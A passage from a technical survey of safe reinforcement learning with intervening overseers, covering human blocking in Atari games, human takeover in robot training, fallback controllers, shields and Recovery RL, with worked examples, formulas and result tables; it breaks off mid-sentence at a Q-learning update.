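The classifier gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer catastrophes but blocks more harmless actions. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is catastrophic and that, at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 1 per cent of the catastrophic actions and blocks 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. In a million proposals, it lets through 10 catastrophes and blocks about 1,000 harmless actions. At a threshold of 0.1, it might let through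 one catastrophe but block 20,000 harmless actions, which could stop the learner from learning the task. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the learner can make progress. But each increase may let through a catastrophe that the previous threshold would have blocked.

### The Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues tested the procedure on three Atari video games, in which they declared certain events catastrophic. Two of the researchers oversaw the first 4.5 hours of training, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. The classifier then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

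| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | Always "up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player dies on the first level | The learner had to choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

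Without oversight, learners caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not prevent the supervised learners from becoming good at Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but deaths still occurred.

There are more ways to die in Road Runner than there are to break the single rule in each of the other two games. An early version of the Road Runner classifier failed when the learner reached states unlike those in the training data. The risk is general, because the person labels a beginner's actions and the classifier must later classify those of a more skilled player that reaches different states. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the learner's behaviour changes.

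The Pong classifier also worked for learners it had not been trained on. It blocked every catastrophe by several of them, including a learner that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is encouraging, but the zone is a fixed strip of the screen, which makes it very easy to recognise.

### Why penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a penalty would be enough without continued blocking. A person blocked the learners' catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards the learners could carry them out and received only a penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward a learner could get in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These learners caused far fewer catastrophes than learners without any oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three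 games.

The Pong learner may have kept attempting catastrophic actions by chance, because its policy gives each action a probability and then draws one at random, so it occasionally picks an unlikely action. *Catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses old knowledge as it trains on new data, could also have been the cause. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a learner with a classifier still attempted catastrophic actions in the long run, with learning switched on or off, and with actions either drawn at random from the policy or always the most probable ones.

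| Learning | Choice of action | Attempted catastrophes per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| On | Random | 0.012 (0.004) |
| On | Most probable | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Off | Random | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Off | Most probable | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness did not help while learning continued, but switching learning off reduced the attempts with or without the randomness. This suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Once the learner avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no penalties, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned from them. Even after the learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability is near 0.3, the learner soon tries the action again and receives a new penalty.

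Such an attempt does no harm while the classifier is in place, so the classifier has to stay on permanently. Stopping the training is a less reliable remedy than the last row of the table suggests, because if training stops while the probability is high, the dangerous policy becomes the final one.

### Dangers that a person can stop in time

Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that the player can avert at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden zone. A lost point, however, may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier, and by the time the ball is about to pass the paddle, no move can prevent the loss. In reachability terms, the game left the safe set when the mistake was made. To prevent the loss, the overseer would have to recognise that mistake as it happened, which takes skill at the game. Blocking the tested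 catastrophes took no such skill, so the experiments don't show how well a person could block mistakes whose consequences come later.

The overseer's speed matters for the same reason. In the Pong experiment, the person took an average of 0.8 seconds to judge one observation. If a person took that long to judge the descending vehicle from the earlier examples, it would drop 2.4 metres at 3 m/s before the person ordered it to brake. It would need another metre to stop under the worst assumed disturbance, so the person would have to start judging at 3.4 metres instead of 1.0.

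### The cost of the overseer's time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $C$ is the total time, $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person must watch for each catastrophic one. In Pong, the classifier needed only 120 examples, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic:

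$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936 \text{ s} \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The total was this low because an untrained learner constantly tried to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, it had learned to stay away, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the person had started with such a learner, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of watching around the clock, to teach the classifier one very simple rule. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which Saunders and colleagues treat as the human limit, the work would take two weeks without a break.

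A learner that is already fairly safe therefore takes the most human time to supervise in this way. Penalties can cause the same problem early in training. In *Space Invaders*, the learner was blocked from shooting the left barrier and responded by staying to the left of it, so it rarely gave the person an example involving the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting those examples would have taken 70 hours, which they avoided by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen. They estimated that *Montezuma's Revenge* would require at least a year of oversight, because a learner of that time might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges.

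The person could save time by watching only when the learner approaches something new. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) proposed a learner that pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and offers its human "parent" two possible actions. The parent can choose one, accept either or reject both. If the learner has already asked $f$ times in the same surroundings, it asks again with probability $p^f$, so it always asks the first time. With $p = 0.5$, the probability drops to 12.5 per cent after three questions, while with $p = 0.99$ it is still 97 per cent.

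Frye and Feige tested the method in small grid worlds, where "surroundings" meant the four neighbouring squares. A danger that depends on anything further away can therefore look familiar. The parent was a program that always answered correctly, so the tests did not measure the effect of human mistakes. Saunders and colleagues set a demanding standard for any such scheme. For every new kind of catastrophe, the algorithm must either block the action or make sure that a person is watching.

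### Taking over a robot

In robotics, the overseer usually takes the controls for a few seconds instead of approving each action. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated quadrotor to land on a small platform. A person first demonstrated the landing, then watched the quadrotor try, and held down a joystick trigger to take over when it went wrong. Combining demonstrations with interventions took 32 per cent less data on average than demonstrations alone to reach the same performance. They call this safe learning because a person can step in when a catastrophic failure seems imminent, though their definition doesn't require that the person succeed in preventing it.

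*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that trains real robot arms using camera images. Training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person then corrects the robot with a six-axis mouse while it practises. The robots learned to insert memory modules into a motherboard, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt around two pulleys. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. After training, the robots succeeded without help in all 100 test trials of each individual task. Robots trained only to imitate people, with a similar amount of human data for most tasks, succeeded in 49.7 per cent of trials on average.

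The person intervened often at first, but the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training. Two of the three tasks compared depended on these corrections. When 200 demonstrations replaced them, success fell to 48 per cent for inserting a memory module and to zero for assembling a car dashboard.

Human takeover was least useful in the tasks where the robot moved fastest. In the third task, flipping an object in a pan, the robot succeeded 100 per cent of the time without corrections. Luo and colleagues did not use corrections for this task or for whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where they considered real-time correction impractical.

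Luo and colleagues relied mainly on a low-level controller, rather than the person, to prevent damage. They required it to be safe enough for the learner to try random actions. For tasks that involve contact, the controller makes the arm yield like a spring and limits how far its target position can move ahead of the arm, which restricts the force. The motherboard still worked after the robot had assembled it, which suggests that training did not damage the delicate parts. However, this is evidence about the whole system, so we cannot tell from it how many accidents the person prevented.

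Taking control can be hazardous if the person's command does not match the robot's current position. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites earlier work in which mismatched takeovers made a robot hand jump abruptly. *PAKT* (2026) describes a system in which the person holds down a button to pause the policy and can then guide the arm by hand. When the person takes over, the controller resets its target to the arm's measured position, which reduces the jump but does not guarantee a limit on the force.

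### Stepping in to speed up learning

People who supervise robots often step in because the robot is wasting time. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated arm on three tasks, in 24 runs, and used a separately trained policy to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as at other times, but in the preceding steps its progress towards the goal had stalled or reversed. People's corrections were also worse than the same kind of action in a full human demonstration. These results show that a record of interventions cannot simply serve as a list of dangerous actions. Because a simulated arm cannot hurt anyone, the study does not show how people would behave next to a dangerous machine.

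Some instructions to operators prioritize learning even after a serious error. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) advises operators to let the robot explore on its own after a severe deviation, within safety limits, and to step in early only if such deviations recur. After five failed episodes in a row, the operator performs the whole task as a demonstration. Under these rules, something other than the operator's judgement about the task has to enforce the safety limits.

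Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, distinguish two reasons for a person to intervene. In their simulation, a robot fits a window into an opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. The installer makes *safety takeovers* when the window is about to jam beyond recovery, and *coverage interventions* to show the robot rare situations under low-risk conditions. After three hours of training, including 12 to 15 minutes of human control, the robot seated the window in every test. The installer uses the camera views to decide when to take over, so someone has to watch even while the robot is in control.

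The need for help also depends on the task. In *Res-HIL* (2026), the human share of control fell during training on an easy peg-in-hole task, but the robot needed help for longer on a harder version.

### Systems that learn when to step in

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that fatigue, slow reactions and cost limit how long a person can supervise training. Its system, AutoSERL, uses one successful demonstration to guide the robot and bring it back after a failure. It is one of several recent attempts to automate the supervisor's routine work.

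Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, train an overseer to detect a lack of progress. A neural network estimates a value $V_t$ between 0 and 1 for how close the robot is to completing the task. The overseer then adds up how far recent progress fell short of an expected rate $\epsilon$:

$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma^i\,\big[\epsilon - (V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of recent steps considered and $\gamma$ gives older steps less weight. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.02$, the value is now 0.3, and the sum covers ten steps with equal weights. If the robot has made no progress in any of them, $R_t = 0.7 \times 10 \times 0.02 = 0.14$. If it has progressed at the expected rate except for one drop of 0.05, $R_t$ is only 0.049. The overseer therefore tolerates a brief setback, such as adjusting a grip, and steps in when the robot is stuck. It looks for a similar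 situation in a memory of past interventions and steers the robot towards a promising state that followed.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, UniIntervene succeeded in 88 per cent of test episodes, compared with 81 per cent for HIL-SERL. People controlled the robot for 14.6 per cent of training steps with UniIntervene and 34.3 per cent with HIL-SERL. Each method was tested on 100 episodes, so the seven-point gap in success rates could be due to chance, but UniIntervene greatly reduced human effort on every task.

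A score based on progress does not reliably detect danger. If a robot advances steadily towards its goal while swinging its elbow close to someone's head, $R_t$ stays low. Deng and colleagues designed the system to address slow, unproductive exploration, which they conclude is the main drawback of human-supervised training, rather than catastrophic failure. They still want a person present for rare and unsafe failures.

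In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the overseer keeps learning during training. It chooses among the learner's policy, a controller that returns the arm to a demonstrated path, and a program that carries out the task's steps using estimated object positions. Calls for help carry a small penalty, and the overseer regularly leaves the learner unassisted for a while to measure how good it has become. On a ring-moving task, the learner's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its own success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

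Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five real tasks, with 60 test episodes per task.

| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

UniIntervene and HIL-SERL had the same success rate here, so UniIntervene's clearest advantage is that it needs less human effort. UniIntervene++ nearly eliminated human control, but it did not reduce intervention overall. Something other than the learner's policy was in control for 56 per cent of its training steps, almost always one of the two automated helpers. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program on two tasks, success fell to zero on both. The 0.77 per cent figure excludes the work of preparing that program and the demonstrations.

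The safety record of these systems is harder to judge because both comparisons measure task success and human effort, neither of which counts collisions or excessive forces. A robot could hit a table during training and still score well on both. Lin and colleagues report that people took over mainly in early training, when the learner could enter unsafe states. The researchers kept human takeover as a safety override outside the learned system, so a person must still be ready to act, although emergencies are now rare.

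Accidents happen when robots explore real surroundings. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes programs for robots and turns its mistakes into rules for later programs. After one robot swung its base into a cabinet, the agent began checking the area that each turn would sweep. It restricted the arm's posture after another robot drove its elbow into a camera.

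## Having a teacher policy or fallback controller intervene

Many machines already have a controller that runs them safely, if not well. An engineer who wants a learner to improve on that controller can keep it as a fallback that takes over when the learner nears an unsafe state. Control engineers used this arrangement before reinforcement learning researchers did. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s so that engineers could upgrade control software on running systems. A complex new controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. A monitor switches to the trusted controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover.

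A controller reacts faster than a person and doesn't tire, but the designer has to choose in advance which states or actions trigger an intervention, which controller takes over, and when the learner gets control back. These choices depend on one another. A weaker fallback needs an earlier trigger, which is why the descending vehicle had to start braking higher up when its fallback used less thrust. Handing control back at the first safe step can cause the chattering seen in the quadrotor flights. Waiting until the end of the episode avoids this, but then the learner never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

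### Trigger states that surround the danger

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, give a condition under which interventions keep a learner safe throughout training. Let $F$ be the set of failure states and $G$ the set of trigger states. The condition is

$$F \subseteq G, \qquad P(x' \mid x,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \notin G,\; x' \in F \text{ and every action } a,$$

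so no action taken outside the trigger states can lead directly to a failure. A rescue must also move the learner to a state outside $G$.

The proof has two cases. If the learner is outside the trigger states, its next action cannot cause a failure. If it is in a trigger state, the rescue replaces its action and takes it out of $G$, which contains all the failures. The learner therefore never fails, whatever policy it follows.

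Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells, with a drop starting at cell 10. If each action moves the robot by at most one cell, only cell 9 needs to trigger an intervention. If an action can move it two cells, it could jump from cell 8 straight to cell 10, so cells 8 and 9 must both be triggers. The band of triggers must be as deep as the longest possible move, including slips and gusts. A two-cell band is therefore too shallow if the robot can slip three cells, even if that happens only once in a million steps. With normally distributed noise, a slip of any length has some probability, so no band is deep enough to guarantee an intervention before the drop.

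The proof also assumes that every rescue succeeds in a single step. If the robot instead slides one more cell towards the drop before the rescue takes effect, triggers at cells 8 and 9 are not enough, because the robot can jump from cell 7 to cell 9 and then slide over the edge. The band must then start at cell 7. From cell 6, the robot can jump no further than cell 8 and slide to cell 9, where the rescue stops it. How deep the band must be therefore depends on the fallback as well as on the learner's moves.

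Turchetta and colleagues assume that all their interventions meet the condition. They argue that this can be realistic because systems such as aircraft stall prevention are almost perfectly safe. They also say that designing an intervention may require approximate knowledge of the local dynamics. The designer therefore needs some knowledge of the danger, even though the learner needs none.

### A teacher that chooses among interventions

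If several interventions all satisfy the condition, a teacher can choose among them solely by how well they help the learner improve. Turchetta and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to cycle, first with training wheels and later with only knee pads. Their method, curriculum induction, searches for a good sequence of interventions by training one learner after another.

A rule describes each sequence by listing the interventions and, for each switch, the reward the learner must reach and the rate of interventions it must stay below. With up to two switches, the rule has seven adjustable values. The teacher trains a new learner under one version of the rule, scores the result, and uses a Gaussian process to choose the next version. The teacher does not need to know how to do the task.

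One test used a simulated frozen lake, a 10 by 10 grid on which the learner had to reach a goal without falling into the water. The learner moved in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and otherwise slipped to one side. The interventions differed in how close to the water they began and where they put the learner. The table shows averages per learner.

| Intervention | Success after training | Failures during training |
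|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 3,076 |
| Next to the water, back one step | 85.0% | 0 |
| Within two cells of the water, back one step | 82.7% | 0 |
| Next to the water, back to the start | 0% | 0 |
| Optimised sequence | 96.0% | 0 |

The optimised sequence first put the learner back one step, which let it find the goal. Later it sent the learner back to the start, which made the consequences of a mistake as severe as they would be without a teacher. The zeros in the last column follow from the design, in which the learner moved one cell at a time, the triggers surrounded the water, and the simulator carried out every rescue perfectly.

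While searching for the sequence, Turchetta and colleagues scored each finished learner by running it in the original environment without rescues, where it could fall in. The table does not count those falls, so the search was less safe than it appears from the table. Their general method includes a protected way of scoring learners, but they did not use it for the final scores in the experiments.

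In a second test, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a flat pad surrounded by rugged ground, without sensing its height above the surface. The trigger states formed a funnel around the pad. Learners with the optimised sequence failed 1.7 times on average during training, compared with 1,251 times for learners without a teacher. After training, both groups landed successfully about as often. The interventions did not guarantee safety here, since some failures remained. The rescue would also be hard to copy in reality, because it instantly placed the spacecraft upright and motionless in a safer position.

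The same sequence also reduced failures among learners with noisy position sensors, from an average of 1,696 to 2.6. The teacher still received exact readings, as it might from a motion-capture system in a laboratory. If the teacher's readings were noisy too, the designer would have to add the possible error to the depth of the band.

### Shields computed from a logical specification

A computer can work out the trigger states if the designer supplies safety rules and a model of what might happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the resulting overseer a *shield*. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "next". The model is an *abstraction*, a simplified version of the environment that has finitely many states and allows everything the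 real environment could do.

Their example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at all times. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres could therefore make the tank overflow, since the level would be at most 97 after one second but could reach 101 after three. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow would raise the level from 93 to 99. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since the tank can lose 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen.

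The computer finds these limits by solving a game, much as in reachability analysis:

1. It combines the rules and the abstraction into a single list of game states, 602 of them for the tank.
2. It removes every state that breaks a rule.
3. It removes every state in which, for some possible observation, no action leads to a remaining state. It repeats this until nothing changes.
4. The shield then allows exactly those actions that lead to a remaining state.

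The system starts in a remaining state, and every allowed action leads to another one, so it never breaks a rule. At least one action is always allowed, so the shield needs no separate fallback controller. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, the action would create a risk of breaking a rule and no later choice could remove that risk.

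The abstraction only needs to cover what matters for the rules. For the tank, it leaves out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the learner is trying to find out. A shield can therefore be much simpler than the system it protects. It can give the learner a list of safe actions or correct an unsafe choice after the learner makes it. Correcting choices also works for a policy that has finished learning.

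Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 102. When an observation contradicts the abstraction, the tank example treats the game as won, and the shield then allows every action. A designer would have to add a separate alarm or emergency controller to handle that case.

### Comparing an action with the fallback's own

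Many existing controllers have a good record from ordinary starting states, but nobody has proved them safe everywhere. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, show how to use such a controller as a fallback. Let $Q(x,a)$ be the probability of failure if the system takes action $a$ in state $x$ and the fallback policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ acts from then on. The overseer intervenes when

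$$Q(x,a) - Q(x,\pi^{\text{safe}}) > \eta,$$

where $Q(x,\pi^{\text{safe}})$ is the risk if the fallback acts immediately and $\eta$ is a small threshold. The difference on the left is called an *advantage*. If the risk would be 5 per cent after the learner's action and 2 per cent under the fallback, the advantage is 0.03.

With exact probabilities and $\eta = 0$, the learner can take only actions that leave the system at least as safe as the fallback would. The risk of a whole run is the fallback's risk at the start plus the average change in risk from each executed action, which is never positive. The fallback therefore has to be safe only from the starting states. The learner may later reach a state from which the fallback would often fail, but the run's total risk already includes the probability of reaching that state.

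An overseer that intervened whenever the risk exceeded a fixed limit would hand control to the fallback even if the fallback were certain to fail. The advantage rule leaves the learner free to try something else in that state, because no action can be worse than the fallback's.

In practice, the probabilities are estimates. With an estimate $\hat{Q}$, Wagener and colleagues prove that

$$\text{risk during training} \le \hat{Q}(x_0,\pi^{\text{safe}}) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma},$$

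where $x_0$ is the starting state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The quantity $\sigma$ limits how far the estimate for any action can fall below the risk implied by the estimates one step later.

This bound is useful only when $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are very small. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a threshold of $\eta = 0.01$ adds 1 to the bound, so it no longer limits the risk. Keeping the increase to 1 percentage point requires $\sigma + \eta$ to be at most 0.0001. Even if the only flaw in $\hat{Q}$ is an error of up to 0.001, $\sigma$ can be nearly 0.002, which adds about 20 percentage points. The bound also discounts risk over time, so a failure that is certain to happen at step 500 contributes only 0.0066.

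Wagener and colleagues describe ways to improve the estimate. An engineer with several existing controllers can take the lowest of their risk estimates for each action and have the fallback choose the action where that value is smallest. The combined rule's $\sigma$ is then no larger than the largest of the original $\sigma$ values. Planning ahead with an accurate model multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$ for each step, so halving $\sigma$ takes 69 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

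The experiments used two simulated robots. One had to move fast around a circle without leaving a region smaller than the circle, and its fallback simply braked. The other was a two-legged runner that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On the runner, the method had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods that only limit expected cost. An overseer using a simple rule based on predicted height allowed no violations during training, but the learner trained with it was unsafe once the overseer was removed. The overseers used a cautious cost that rose as the robot approached failure, so the results do not show how well the interventions work with a less cautious estimate.

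To apply the method, an engineer needs the fallback's overall failure rate, which they can measure by running it repeatedly from the starting states. The trigger also depends on the risk after actions that the fallback would never take. Estimating that risk requires a model or data from a learner that tried those actions. The tests used both models and a learned estimate.

### Learning the trigger and the recovery from past failures

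*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns a fallback controller rather than assuming that a safe one already exists. It first trains a neural network to estimate the risk of each action, and a recovery policy to reduce that risk, on recorded data that include failures. While the learner trains, the recovery policy acts whenever the estimated risk of the learner's proposed action exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The learner regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action. The risk estimate and the recovery policy continue to improve with new data.

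The first failures happen before this training begins. In a maze task, the researchers repeatedly steered a simulated robot into the nearest wall, and 1,163 of the 10,000 recorded steps contained a violation. With a real surgical robot that had to avoid plastic obstacles, 649 of the 6,000 steps contained one. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that people can supervise this stage and keep the failures under control. This is reasonable when a failure means touching a plastic block, but not when a single failure would destroy the machine.

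The estimated risk of an action is

$$Q(x,a) = c(x) + (1-c(x))\,\gamma\, E[Q(x^+,a^+)],$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 in a violation and 0 otherwise, and $x^+$ and $a^+$ are the next state and action. A violation that is certain to happen in $k$ steps therefore has a risk of $\gamma^k$. In a task where a simulated arm had to pick up a block without toppling its neighbours, one version used $\gamma = 0.75$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$. A certain violation four steps ahead then has a risk of 0.32 and triggers the recovery policy, but one five steps ahead has a risk of 0.24 and does not. In the maze, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.15$, the trigger looked only two steps ahead. If a recovery takes longer than that, the trigger comes too late, as it does when a band of trigger cells is too shallow.

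Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred. The ranges cover two versions of the recovery policy.

| Task | Violations with the recovery policy active |
|---|---|
| Maze | 83–86% |
| Maze, from camera images | 58–72% |
| Picking up a block | 95–98% |
| Picking up a block near a moving arm | 27–55% |
| Surgical robot, from camera images | 0% |

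In the simpler block task, the overseer nearly always detected the danger, but the rescue failed because the recovery policy was poor or started too late. With the surgical robot, the overseer missed the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues find the block-task result encouraging and suggest that the trigger could call a person instead. This would help only if the person had time to act.

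The main comparison used the ratio of successes to violations. By this measure, Recovery RL was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the surgical robot, where each method had three runs. However, a system with 1,000 successes and 100 violations has almost the same ratio as one with 100 successes and 10 violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work, so the evidence that the recovery policy is safe comes only from tests.

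### Teacher guidance that fades

A teacher that intervenes too often can keep the learner from outperforming it. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces the interventions during training. The learner practises changing lanes on a simulated motorway. The teacher is a policy trained earlier in a simpler simulation, where it earned reward only for covering distance.

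The trigger depends on the gap to nearby vehicles. When the gap is shorter than the distance the car travels in 1.2 seconds, the cost is

$$c = 1 - \frac{\text{gap}}{1.2 \times \text{speed}},$$

and otherwise it is zero. At 20 m/s the required gap is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres costs 0.25. If the cost exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the teacher drives for the rest of the episode. The teacher acts only after the gap has become too short, and nothing ensures that the car can still avoid a crash at that point.

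After each period of 4,000 steps, the threshold changes according to how often the teacher has been in control:

$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + 0.5\,(r^* - \hat{r}),$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the recent share of steps under the teacher's control and $r^*$ is a target share. The threshold always stays between zero and a fixed maximum. The best target in the tests was 5 per cent. If the teacher was in control for 2 per cent of steps, the threshold rises by 0.015. If it was in control for 15 per cent, the threshold falls by 0.05.

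This rule reinforces itself because a higher threshold leads to fewer interventions even if the learner drives as before, and fewer interventions raise the threshold again. A falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that the learner has become safer. A designer could avoid the problem by measuring the learner's costs against a fixed standard and raising the threshold only when those costs fall.

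Huang and colleagues prove a bound on how far the return earned with interventions can differ from the teacher's own, but they state that it does not guarantee safety. The bound is also very loose. With their discount factor of 0.99 and five possible actions, it is informative only if more than 99.4 per cent of the difference between the teacher's and learner's policies falls in states where the teacher is in control.

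After training, the learner crashed in 1 to 2 per cent of test episodes, depending on traffic density, while a method that only limited expected cost crashed in 5 to 6 per cent. In simulations that replayed recorded traffic from a real motorway, the learner crashed in 9 per cent of episodes and the other method in 15 per cent. Huang and colleagues also report fewer crashes during training than with the other methods. In simulated medium traffic, replacing the changing threshold with a fixed one raised the final crash rate from 1 to 6 per cent.

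They also tested the teacher alone, which is the most direct check of its safety. In medium traffic it crashed in about 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 75 per cent for an untrained learner. But the teacher drove from the start of each episode in that test, whereas in training it took over just after the learner had come too close to another vehicle. Its crash rate from those states could be much higher.

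### From which states the teacher is safe

A record of safe driving covers only the situations that the driver gets into. A cautious driver keeps a long gap, so years without an accident are little evidence that the driver could recover from the situations a learner will create, such as a gap of 5 metres at motorway speed.

Engineers can test the teacher by starting it from the trigger states, where it is meant to take over. If 299 rescues from randomly chosen trigger states all succeed, the failure rate is below 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This result applies only to the mix of states in the test. As the learner improves, it may reach the trigger states faster or from new directions, and engineers then have to repeat the tests. On a real machine, each failed test is an accident of the kind the teacher is supposed to prevent, so engineers usually need a simulator, whose accuracy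 they must check separately.

With a model and a disturbance bound, a computer can calculate the answer for a particular fallback. The calculation is the same as for the safe set, except that the fallback's action replaces the best possible one:

$$V^{\text{fb}}(x) = \min\Big\{ l(x),\; \min_{d \in D} V^{\text{fb}}\big(f(x,\pi^{\text{safe}}(x),d)\big) \Big\}.$$

As before, $l(x)$ is the present margin to failure and $f$ gives the next state. The fallback can keep the system safe if it takes over in any state where $V^{\text{fb}} \geq 0$. The region of such states lies inside the full safe set and may be much smaller if the fallback is weak. The overseer should intervene whenever the learner's action could put the next state outside this region under some disturbance within the bound.

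When the robot slides one cell before the fallback takes effect, the fallback works from cell 8 but not from cell 9. An overseer that checks each proposed action can let the robot stay in cell 7 and block only the two-cell jump to cell 9. An overseer that sees only the robot's position has to intervene at cell 7, because the next move could be that jump.

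## How interventions change what the learner learns

When an overseer replaces an action, the next state and the reward result from the replacement, not from the learner's choice. The learner's data therefore reflect both the learner's behavior and the overseer's. This is true whether a person, a classifier or a computed safe set triggers the intervention. The learner's conclusions from the data depend on which of the two actions is recorded.

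### Which action gets the credit

Suppose a robot beside a drop can wait for a reward of 3, turn away for a reward of 5, or drive forward over the edge for a reward of −100. Whenever the learner proposes driving forward, the overseer makes the robot turn away instead, and the learner receives 5. If the learner credits this reward to the action it proposed, it will estimate the value of driving forward as 5. A learner that has so far proposed only waiting and driving forward will then rate driving forward above waiting.

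The table shows what the learner would estimate under several ways of handling the intervention.

| After an intervention, the computer | Drive forward | Turn away | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| records the proposed action | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| records the proposed action with a penalty of 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| records the executed action | no data | 5 | 3 |
| records both, with the penalty on the proposed action | 1 | 5 | 3 |
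| ends the episode without a reward | 0 | 5 | 3 |

The first four options come from *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's tests on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, penalizing each intervention improved training.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends learning values from the executed action, because otherwise the learner assigns outcomes to actions that never took place. The alternative is to treat the overseer as part of the environment. The action "drive forward" then means "ask to drive forward", and its estimated value of 5 is correct while the overseer is present but wrong by 105 once the overseer is gone.

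A model of the machine's motion must always learn from the executed action. Suppose the learner in the vertical vehicle proposes cutting the motors, which would give a net acceleration of −9.8 m/s², but the fallback commands +6 m/s². If the vehicle accelerates at 5.7 m/s², the disturbance is −0.3 m/s². Subtracting the proposed action instead would give a disturbance of +15.5 m/s². Eisele and colleagues therefore train their motion model on the executed action and their policy on the proposed one, with a penalty equal to the distance between the two actions.

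### Learning from one's own actions or from others'

*On-policy* methods learn only from actions that the current policy chose, while *off-policy* methods can also use data from other controllers. A typical on-policy method makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected, and assumes that each recorded action was a random draw from the policy. That assumption is badly wrong if the fallback's action had a one-in-a-thousand chance under the policy but appears in the data at every intervention. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) therefore says that on-policy methods must record the action the policy proposed. Off-policy methods can record either the proposed or the executed action, and recording the executed action lets the learner learn from the filter as it would from an expert.

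Q-learning, a common off-policy method, estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ in each state $s$. After each step it makes the update

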